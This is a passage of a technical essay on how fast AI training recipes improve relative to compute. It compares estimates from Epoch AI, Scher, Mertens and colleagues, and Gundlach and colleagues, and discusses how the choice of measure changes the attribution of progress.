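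Whitfill suggests two remedies. One is to run experiments in which the researcher assigns the compute or the recipe. The other is to find what economists call an instrument, something that changes how much compute a laboratory uses without affecting the quality of its recipes. A delayed chip delivery might qualify.

### A combined score for many benchmarks

Perplexity on Wikipedia text is a poor measure of a model's ability in mathematics or programming, and a typical benchmark is useful for only a year or two before the best models score near the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, addresses both problems by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number. The predicted score is an S-shaped function of the difference between them, so a model whose capability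 equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5 has 2.65.

The team then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The slope k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the recipe. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's models, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, each with four models of different sizes built with the same recipe. This partly answers Whitfill's objection, because the recipe hardly varies within a family, so a difference in recipe quality cannot be mistaken for an effect of compute.

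The average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a yearly gain of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The weakness is that k depends on only twelve models, and the three families disagree:

| Family used for the slope | k | Yearly gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7 to 50) |

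The team was suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. Estimating the compute slope, k, from all the models at once gave a yearly gain of only 2.7×. That is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so k includes some of the benefit of the recipes. An ordinary regression on compute and date gave 20×. All these figures use the same capability scale, and they differ mainly because the effect of extra compute was estimated in different ways.

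### Drawing lines through a few models

Aaron Scher used a simpler method, which needs no formula for the effect of compute. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, took training-compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of target scores, the method has three steps:

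1. Find the first model to reach the target.
2. Find each later model that reached it with less training compute than any model before.
3. Plot the compute of these record-setting models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fit a straight line.

The slope of the line is the yearly fall in the compute needed for that score. Here are six of the thirteen targets:

| Target score | Record-setting models | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
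|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16× |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210× |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2× |

The median across the targets is 16× a year. Scher also averaged the logarithmic slopes, weighting each target by a personal judgement of how informative it is, which gave 57×, the "60×" of the title. Without the target of 45, the same weights give about 25×.

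The method can produce implausible figures, such as a 30,000-fold improvement in recipes in a year, because it converts short-term differences into yearly rates. If a model needs r times less compute than one released t years earlier, the yearly rate is r^(1/t), which becomes enormous when t is small. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and matched it with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A factor of 5 in a twelfth of a year gives a yearly rate of 5¹², or about 244 million. When Scher included models with less certain compute estimates, Grok 4 among them, one target had a yearly rate above 10¹⁶.

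More models and a longer period would reduce this problem, but the method also has a bias that more data would not remove. It picks the model with the lowest compute at every step, so a model whose compute has been underestimated is especially likely to set a record. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year because of a few mistaken entries in the database. The estimate can also be too high if the first model to reach a score used far more compute than it needed. Grok 3 was the first to reach 45, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less compute, but Anthropic's researchers had not discovered all those savings in that week.

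A commenter on the essay argued that the results depended on inefficient models such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Scher removed both, and the median stayed at 16× while the weighted average fell to 44×. The commenter withdrew that claim but still argued that the method is unreliable because its estimates vary so much between targets. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a similar exercise as a check on its main result. The yearly rates from that exercise ranged from 2× to 400×, with a median of around 10×, and the team considered them less reliable than the estimate from the three families.

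Scher's overall estimate for the coming year was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. The commenter ended up fairly close, forecasting that the compute needed for a score of 65 would fall about 13-fold in a year.

### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Scher's figures measure catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the rise in the best level that a given amount of compute can achieve. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because the old and new models both exist. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how well an old training recipe would perform with today's compute, and usually nobody has run that experiment.

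Developers who are catching up have advantages the pioneer lacked. They know the goal is achievable, and they may know roughly how the pioneer reached it. They can also train a small model on a larger model's outputs (distillation) or use an existing model to write training text. These methods can greatly reduce the compute needed to train the small model, but distillation and fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations do not take capabilities beyond those of the best existing models.

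Whether to include distilled models therefore depends on the question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes them from its main estimate because it aims to relate a model's capability to the compute used to train it. Scher includes them because anyone trying to catch up, he argues, will use whatever models are available. For judging what researchers contribute beyond compute, it is better to exclude them, because otherwise some of the earlier model's training compute is counted as an improvement in the recipe. In practice, distilled models are hard to identify, since companies often do not disclose how they trained their models.

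Frontier progress could in principle be the faster of the two. If extra compute brings diminishing improvement near the frontier, matching a better recipe by scale alone might take a vast amount of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that, with training compute held fixed, better recipes would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. But this figure is not independent of the 6× estimate, because the formula assumes that the slope k is constant, which makes the rise in capability and the fall in compute the same quantity in different units. If new recipes change the slope, the two have to be measured separately, and the study had too few models to do that.

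Reasoning models complicate the comparison further. Scher used their scores at the highest reasoning effort, so part of the apparent saving in training compute comes from using more compute each time the model answers. With about a tenth of the training compute, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat a larger Qwen model released seven and a half months earlier, but it was more expensive to run because it wrote many more tokens per answer.

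### Estimates from 2026

Ho reviewed this evidence for Epoch AI in 2026 and found estimates of yearly efficiency gains whose error bars together spanned about 1.1× to 300×. His own best guess is 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though he acknowledges that the guess is somewhat arbitrary. Several different methods and a few direct comparisons support a rate of at least several times a year. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

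A tenfold efficiency gain each year is hard to reconcile with how little the models have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released nearly six years apart, so that rate implies about a millionfold gain between them, yet both are recognizably the same kind of network. Ho suspects that much of the gain comes from better data and from changes to the training recipe that help more at larger scale.

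*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares Ho and colleagues' eight-month figure with a guess of about 4× a year by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and an estimate of about 3× a year from the falling price of using models. The price estimate adjusts for cheaper hardware and covers only models with open weights, to limit the effect of changing profit margins. The three figures agree closely, but they measure different things. Prices reflect the cost of running a model, which can fall without any improvement in training.

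Recent work still relies largely on these older estimates. *The Closing Window* (August 2026), on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3× to 60× a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) lists 3× for pre-training and both 3.5× and 10× for the whole process, and cautions that compute estimates for models released since 2024 are uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) pools four estimates, including nine months for ImageNet, Ho and colleagues' original 8.4 months, and a price-based rate of 3.22× a year with a 90% interval of 1.54× to 6.75×. The data behind the 8.4-month estimate end in 2023, before the first reasoning models.

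## What fraction of improvement comes from recipes

Calculating what fraction of progress comes from recipes requires comparing their yearly efficiency gain with the growth of training compute. Published figures for the recipes' share run from 5% to 70%, and one 2026 study finds that compute can account for the entire improvement of the best models. The studies disagree less about how fast recipes improve than these figures suggest, because they measure shares of different quantities.

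### Shares of the growth in effective compute

Between 2014 and 2023, the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimate adds up to an efficiency gain of about 22,000×. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, doubling roughly every six months. Effective compute therefore grew about 22-billion-fold. Logarithms turn the product of the two factors into a sum, and a sum has shares:

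log₁₀(22,000) ≈ 4.34

log₁₀(1,000,000) = 6

recipes' share = 4.34 / (4.34 + 6) ≈ 42%

Compute gets the other 58%, which Ho and colleagues round up rather generously to "slightly under two-thirds."

If both factors grow steadily, the length of the period cancels out and only the doubling times matter:

recipes' share = compute's doubling time / (compute's doubling time + recipes' doubling time)

Doubling times of 6 months for compute and 8.4 months for recipes again give recipes a 42% share. That share is uncertain, because the later version of Ho and colleagues' study puts the recipes' doubling time anywhere between 2 and 22 months, which corresponds to a share between 75% and 21%. In 2026, Ho guessed that recipes improve 10× a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that compute grows 4.1× a year, so Ho's guess gives recipes a 62% share. The range around the guess, 2×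 to 50×, gives 33% to 73%.

Hardware and algorithmic gains are easier to separate in older fields of computing, because anyone can run an old program on a new machine. Ho and colleagues describe a comparison of programs from around 2001 and from 2020 for linear programming, a standard type of planning problem. Hardware became 20 times faster and the algorithms 9 times faster, so algorithms account for 42% of the improvement on a log scale. On a harder variant, where some quantities must be whole numbers, the algorithms became 50 times faster and their share is 57%.

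### Shapley shares of the fall in error

Most people care about a model's errors more than its effective compute, and errors do not fall in proportion to compute. Suppose that error equals effective compute raised to the power −0.1, starting from an error of 1. Compute then grows by a factor of 10⁶ and recipes improve by a factor of 10⁴. Effective compute grows by 10¹⁰ and the error falls to 0.1, a drop of 0.9. The recipes' part of that drop depends on which change one makes first:

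| Order of the changes | Error after the first change | Compute's share of the fall | Recipes' share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, then recipes | 0.251 | 83% | 17% |
| Recipes, then compute | 0.398 | 33% | 67% |
| Average of the two orders | | 58% | 42% |

Whichever change comes first gets more of the credit because there is more error left to remove. The average in the last row is the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players. It averages over every possible order, of which there are six with three factors and 24 with four. Erdil and Besiroglu chose it because it is the only rule with a certain set of desirable properties, including that the shares always add up to the whole and that two factors that play the same part get the same share.

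The Shapley share in this example is close to the log share of 4/10, or 40%, but the two can differ more. If the exponent were −1 instead of −0.1, either change alone would remove nearly all the error, so the Shapley share would be almost exactly 50%, while the log share would still be 40%.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider tested both orders, new software first and new hardware first, on SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a list of logical conditions. According to Ho and colleagues, solvers from 2019 on a computer from 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. Two factors that produce equal gains on their own have equal Shapley values, so software and hardware each get about half the credit.

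For neural networks, the two Epoch AI studies had to use their fitted formulas to predict how the missing combinations would have performed. "Scaling" in this table includes larger training sets as well as more compute or more parameters:

| From | To | Recipes | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Images** | | | |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 58% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 75% |
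| **Language** | | | |
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM, an improved recurrent network (2016) | 41% | 59% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 (2021) | 19% | 81% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | 5% | 95% |

Across all their comparisons, Erdil and Besiroglu attribute 25% to 70% of the improvement in image classification to recipes, and Ho and colleagues attribute 5% to 40% of the improvement in language modelling to recipes. The image results barely change when Erdil and Besiroglu measure improvement in log-odds instead of percentage points of accuracy. For example, the lowest share falls from 24.9% to 24.0%.

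In both fields, recipes get a smaller share when the comparison involves later and larger models. This does not mean that recipes improved more slowly, because both formulas assume a constant rate of progress and treat a model's recipe as better only because of its release date. The 5% for GPT-2 reflects about one average year of progress alongside a big jump in scale, and it would be the same whatever OpenAI had changed in the recipe. Ho and colleagues think that investment in compute outpaced the improvement in recipes. They considered two other explanations, that innovation had slowed or that nothing after the transformer mattered as much, but their estimates show no drop in the rate of progress after 2018.

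The Shapley shares for language are far below the 42% log share from the same study, probably in part because the fitted formula assigns nearly all recipe progress to better use of data, and extra data helps less in that formula than extra parameters do. Ten times the effective data cuts the data penalty by 9%, while ten times the effective parameters cuts the parameter penalty by 14%. The split between data and parameters was poorly determined, so the low Shapley shares are less certain than they appear.

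### Scores of 809 language models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, allow recipes to differ between companies. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and estimates of their training compute. They converted each score y, corrected for random guessing, into log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 73% has log-odds of 1. Then they fitted this equation:

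log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

The period effect measures progress that all developers share. The developer effect is the "secret sauce" of the title, and may include private techniques, better data or larger models used as teachers. The residual is what is specific to one model.

Dividing an effect by the coefficient on compute converts it into an efficiency gain. The last of the three periods, from July 2024, has an effect of 0.692 relative to the first, which ended in September 2023:

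shared efficiency gain = 10^(0.692/0.789) ≈ 7.5

The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5× a year, close to Ho and colleagues' rate of about 3×. But the effect was already 0.702 in the middle period, so all of the measured gain came between the first period and the second.

Mertens and colleagues used the equation to break down the rise in the best score from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They also used it to break down the fall in the compute that major developers needed to score 15%, from Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

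| | Best model | Smallest model scoring at least 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% → 84.6% | 16.6% → 18.0% |
| Training compute | up about 5,000× | down about 50× |
| Contribution of compute to log-odds | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Residual | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

In the first column, compute accounts for more than the whole improvement. In the second, models got smaller without getting worse, so compute's contribution is negative and better recipes made up for it. Compute fell nearly 8,000-fold if small developers are included. The same equation fitted to the same data can therefore be used to credit all of the improvement to either compute or recipes, depending on whether the question is about the best models or about matching an old score with less compute.

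The first column depends heavily on GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published its training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used a figure from the website LifeArchitect.ai, whose estimates they describe as substantially uncertain. If the figure is ten times too high and the slope is held fixed, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.1 and the residual rises from −1.3 to −0.5. The residual of −1.3 is also odd because it is large enough to cancel both shared progress and OpenAI's advantage over Meta, which would make GPT-4.5's overall recipe less efficient than a 2023 model's.

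Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, which makes DeepSeek V3 the best model, with a score of 73.2%. Compute contributes 1.5 in this version. The printed total gain of 2.5 must be a mistake, because the two scores imply only 1.8. Compute still accounts for about four-fifths of that 1.8.

A bigger concern is that the slope of 0.79 comes mostly from small models. Mertens and colleagues also fitted the equation to the 61 larger models from major developers and got a slope of only 0.47. With that slope, a 5,000-fold increase in compute adds 1.7 to the log-odds, about two-thirds of the improvement, instead of 2.9. The shared efficiency gain rises from 7.5× to about 51×. The sample is small, but it is the one most relevant to the frontier, and its lower slope means that recipes could account for much more of the improvement.

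### Differences between and within companies

Microsoft's models use compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's use it only 2.3 times as efficiently. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so imprecise that none differs significantly from the estimate for small developers. The data therefore cannot show whether the companies with the best models also have better recipes.

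The differences within a company are nearly as large. Among the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile of the residual is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th percentile, after adjusting for developer and release period. Mertens and colleagues suggest that this spread reflects experimentation, specialization and fine-tuning, and perhaps luck in training. Because of this spread, a single model may not be representative of its company's recipe.

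Mertens and colleagues also calculate Shapley shares, but theirs divide up the variation in scores across models. In the full sample, compute explains 32% of the variation, the developer 14% and shared progress about 7%, leaving a residual of 47%. Among major developers alone, compute explains 45%.

A share of this kind does not measure how much recipes contributed to improvement over time, because it depends on how much each factor varied in the sample. If all 809 models had come out in the same month, shared progress would have explained none of the variation, however quickly recipes were improving, and the same would be true of compute if all developers had used the same amount. In the real sample, compute had far more opportunity to produce differences, since a model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th, while the release dates span only two and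 a half years.

### Can a joint result be divided at all?

The biologist Richard Lewontin made this point about genetics in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974). Researchers had been dividing the variation in human traits between genes and environment. Lewontin objected that such a division describes only one population in one range of environments. The shares can change when the population changes, even if genes and environments still affect the trait in the same way.

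Lewontin's deeper objection was that if one person mixes the mortar and another lays the bricks, there is no sensible way to say how much of the wall is due to each, whereas if both lay bricks, one can count how many each has laid.

Training a model requires both a recipe and compute, so it makes no sense to ask how much of a finished model's ability comes from compute. Yet Mertens and colleagues state, as one of their main results, that compute explains 77% of the performance of the best early model and 88% of that of the best late one. These shares of each model's level of performance depend on the starting point chosen. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if the starting point is a model trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Starting from 10²¹ FLOP instead would give 62% and 84%.

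Changes are easier to divide between causes than levels are. If a rectangle becomes 10 times as long and 100 times as wide, its area grows 1,000-fold. In base-10 logarithms, length contributes one unit of that growth and width contributes two, whichever changes first. This partly answers Lewontin, and it is why the 42% log share does not depend on the order of the changes.

Taking logarithms makes the shares independent of order only if the factors multiply, which for recipes means that the efficiency gain is the same at every scale. Suppose that compute grows 100-fold, and that a new recipe multiplies efficiency by 2 at the old scale and by 10 at the new one. Effective compute, measured against the old recipe, grows 1,000-fold. The recipe's log share is ln 2 / ln 1,000, or 10%, if the recipe changes before compute grows, and ln 10 / ln 1,000, or 33%, if it changes afterward.

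For many purposes it is better to report what each factor would have achieved alone than to divide the improvement between them. In the toy example with the exponent of −0.1, compute alone would have achieved 83% of the fall in error, and recipes alone 67%. Although these figures add up to 150%, each has a clear meaning as the share of the fall that would have happened if the other factor had not changed. A forecaster who expects the supply of chips to stall needs the 67% figure, and the Shapley share of 42% would be misleading.

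### Better models with less training compute

Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025, and they left out ten reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute these models use when answering. They report that when these models are included, progress at the frontier appears to depend less on scale, although compute is still the largest factor. OpenAI's GPT-5 fits the compute-driven account much less well. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 and still beat it at many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

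Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training. Until late 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques for training reasoning models then let them reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who used to spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get an equally good model for $20 million and $2 million, about a ninth of the original total. Epoch AI intends these numbers only as a rough guide.

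When a model improves and its training compute falls, compute's share of the improvement is negative and the recipes' share is above 100%. GPT-5 is an extreme case, but most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. The compute of the largest training runs was growing about 5× a year, but those runs did not always produce the best models. The estimated shares therefore depend heavily on which models are compared. Compute accounts for nearly all of the improvement in a comparison that ends with GPT-4.5, while recipes account for all of it in a comparison of GPT-4.5 with GPT-5.

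These figures count only the final training run. Based on press reports of OpenAI's projected spending, Epoch AI estimates that the company's total research compute cost about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did. Epoch AI also expected the dip in training compute to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more than GPT-4.5. Scaling up post-training took little compute only because it started out so small.

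### How the choice of score changes the answer

Pre-training loss, the measure behind Ho and colleagues' shares, does not capture post-training gains like GPT-5's. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed this measure, in the form of perplexity, as a common yardstick for the industry. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that other AI development techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict data. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

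Figures that Anthropic released with the reply show how much this leaves out. The table gives the loss and the score on Anthropic's internal capability index for four OpenAI models, as reported by 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
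| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Loss did not improve from GPT-4o to o3, so by that measure there is no gain to divide between compute and recipes. The index rose by 22 points, however, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Similarly, the index rose from 130 to 140 between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while loss hardly changed. The two measures also rank models differently, since GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below both o1 and o3 on the index.

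The measures also give different dates for when progress sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models on text from its own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. On Epoch AI's capability index, progress sped up in April 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score has risen almost twice as fast since then as in the two years before. A study of 2024 and 2025 would therefore find slow progress if it used loss, and unusually fast progress, largely from post-training, if it used the index.

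Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's data. Loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Pre-training has been improving again since GPT-5.3. The loss figures alone do not show whether more compute or better recipes caused this improvement, but a METR staff member whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks greater compute efficiency is a very large part of the recent speed-up in AI research.

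Loss has other problems as a measure. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz passes on a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a highly capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it would give that text zero probability.

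They also list the weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges, one of which is that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Without knowing that floor, we can't convert a fall in loss into a definite increase in effective compute. The toy example assumes that the part of the loss above the floor is proportional to effective compute to the power −0.1. Under that assumption, the fall from 0.902 to 0.876 takes about twice as much effective compute if the floor is 0.5, and about 19 times as much if it is 0.8. If a developer had used ten times the training compute to get there, its recipe would seem worse than before with a floor of 0.5 and better with a floor of 0.8.

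Benchmarks avoid these problems, but they too give different results from one another. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on a set of hard mathematics problems, the gain from shared progress was 11× instead of 7.5×, and compute's share of the best model's performance fell slightly over time instead of rising. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, one of four measures, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration when reasoning models arrived. Models taking WeirdML get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such tasks. If so, the share of progress attributed to recipes on a benchmark depends partly on whether developers were training for the skills it tests.

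## Recipe changes whose value grows with compute

Researchers who estimate yearly efficiency gains usually assume that a better recipe saves the same percentage of compute on a small training run as on a large one. Josephson gives layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, as an example of a change that does behave this way. It sped up the much smaller networks of 2016, and developers still use it. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs, helps very little at small scale and much more at large scale. If the most important changes are like multi-query attention, buying more chips is enough to raise the measured efficiency gain.

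### Deriving the effect

Call L the part of the loss above the floor that no model can get below. Suppose L falls with compute as aC^(−α) under the old recipe and as bC^(−β) under the new one. The exponents α and β say how quickly extra compute reduces the loss. To find the compute-equivalent gain, set the two losses equal, with the old recipe using compute C and the new one using C_new:

a × C^(−α) = b × C_new^(−β)

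C_new = (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β)

gain = C / C_new = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is greater than α, the gain grows with compute. With β = 1.2α, for example, the exponent on C is 1 − 1/1.2, or one sixth, so a million-fold rise in compute raises the gain tenfold without any further change to the recipe.

C in this formula is the old recipe's compute, but analysts usually know the new model's compute instead. In terms of the new model's compute, the gain is (a/b)^(1/α) × C_new^(β/α − 1). With the same 20% difference between the exponents, the gain grows as C_new^0.2, so a million-fold rise in the compute used to train new models raises it about 16-fold.

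A gain can also shrink with scale, if β is smaller than α. Filtering the training data may be an example. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a paper which claims that filtering helps at low compute but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

### Testing the components one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT try to trace the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimate to particular inventions. They began with a transformer of only 3.6 million parameters and swapped out one modern component at a time. They measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the versions could reach.

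| Change | What it affects | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing before each layer's main step instead of after | how steadily the network trains | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | the optimizer | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | how the network represents word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | the function applied inside each layer | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | a simpler form of normalization | 1.09× |
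| Newer learning-rate schedules | step size over the course of training | under 1.05× |

Together, the components improve efficiency even less than these figures suggest. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" by returning four parts of the modern transformer to roughly their 2017 form. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version is 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured gain was 1.33 times. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that dominated language modelling before 2017. The separate gains in that comparison multiply to 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times.

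Both predictions are too high by a factor of about 2.7, so nearly all of the overestimate comes from the small changes rather than the switch of architecture. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a network suit one another, so an old part does worse in a modern network than in its original one. Testing parts one at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed. The size of this effect is uncertain because these gains come from curves fitted to many runs, and comparing individual runs gives different gains, 2.7× over the Retro Transformer and 5.9× over the LSTM.

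Gundlach and colleagues then included the largest plausible gains from changes they had not tested, using figures from other papers: 2× for mixture-of-experts models (which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks), 3× for better data and 1.6× for better tokenizers. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76×, which is about 290 times too small to explain 22,000×.

### How LSTMs and transformers scale

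All of those tests used small amounts of compute, so Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gain at larger scale. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward, while a transformer compares all the tokens in a passage with one another directly. The team trained LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers of up to 29 million on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each type. They subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the losses and fitted the formula L = aC^(−α) to the best results at each level of compute:

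| Recipe | a | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the newer components save roughly the same percentage of compute at every scale. Changing the optimizer also made little difference to the exponent. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower. The modern transformer is 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4.

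Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023. The published constants for the LSTM and the Retro Transformer give the gain at that scale:

gain = (39.7/74.9)^(1/0.067) × (1.3 × 10²²)^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ 1,400

The paper's own figure is 1,309, a difference small enough to come from rounding in the exponents.

### The correction from Kaplan to Chinchilla

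The second change that matters more at scale is the one in the Gopher and Chinchilla example, which is to increase model size and the amount of training text at about the same rate. Under Kaplan and colleagues' advice, model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text only as C^0.27, where C is training compute. Later papers trace the mistake to the small size of Kaplan and colleagues' models, to leaving some parameters out of the count, and to using the same warm-up period at the start of training for runs of different lengths.

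At around 10¹⁹ FLOP, the two rules recommend almost the same model, so following the wrong one costs nothing. On larger runs, the cost grows. Gundlach and colleagues calculate the gain from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, but with its original constants. Repeating the calculation with Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants gives lower gains:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain, original constants | Gain, corrected constants |
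|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 1.8× | 1.5× |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7× | 2.4× |
| 10²³ | 7.3× | 3.9× |
| 10²⁴ | 18× | 7.8× |

These figures describe a developer who followed Kaplan's rule exactly. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many historical models nobody knows which rule, if any, the developers used.

### The extrapolated total

At 2023 compute levels, the gains multiply to

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

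Replacing an LSTM with a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule gives the 352× gain, and then correcting the rule gives the 3.7×. The remaining 2.6× covers everything that Gundlach and colleagues treat as equally useful at every scale, and most of it comes from the assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts. In logarithms, the first two changes make up 88% of the total gain, and the transformer alone makes up 72%.

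Correcting the Chinchilla constants would not change the total. Gundlach and colleagues calculate the transformer's 352× by dividing the effect of Kaplan's rule out of the 1,309× gain of a properly sized transformer. A smaller Chinchilla gain of 2.4× would raise the transformer's part to about 550×.

Older write-ups quote other totals, such as 21,400×, because they use the first version of the paper, which extrapolated to the larger compute budgets of 2025.

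The two changes can explain much of the progress that Ho and colleagues measured, but the match is looser than Gundlach and colleagues suggest. They report a remaining gap of 6.5×, which is 22,000 divided by 3,360, but the two totals cover different periods. Ho and colleagues' 22,000× runs from 2014 to 2023, while the 3,360× runs from 2012. At 2.83× a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to Ho and colleagues, eleven years of progress would come to about 93,000×, which makes the gap nearly 28×. The 3,360× total works out to only 2.1× a year over the same eleven years.

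Progress was much slower at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP could be only about 20×, less than the 32× from ten years of Moore's law.

### What the transformer was worth

Published estimates of the transformer's compute-equivalent gain differ by a factor of about 50:

| Source | Gain | Compared with | Performance measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 7.2× | all other architectures in their data | loss on Wikipedia and Penn Treebank |
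| Hernandez and Brown | 61× | a translation system from 2014 | English–French translation |
| Hernandez and Brown | 9× | GNMT, a translation system from about a year earlier | translation |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 352× | a one-layer LSTM, at 2023 compute | loss on web text |

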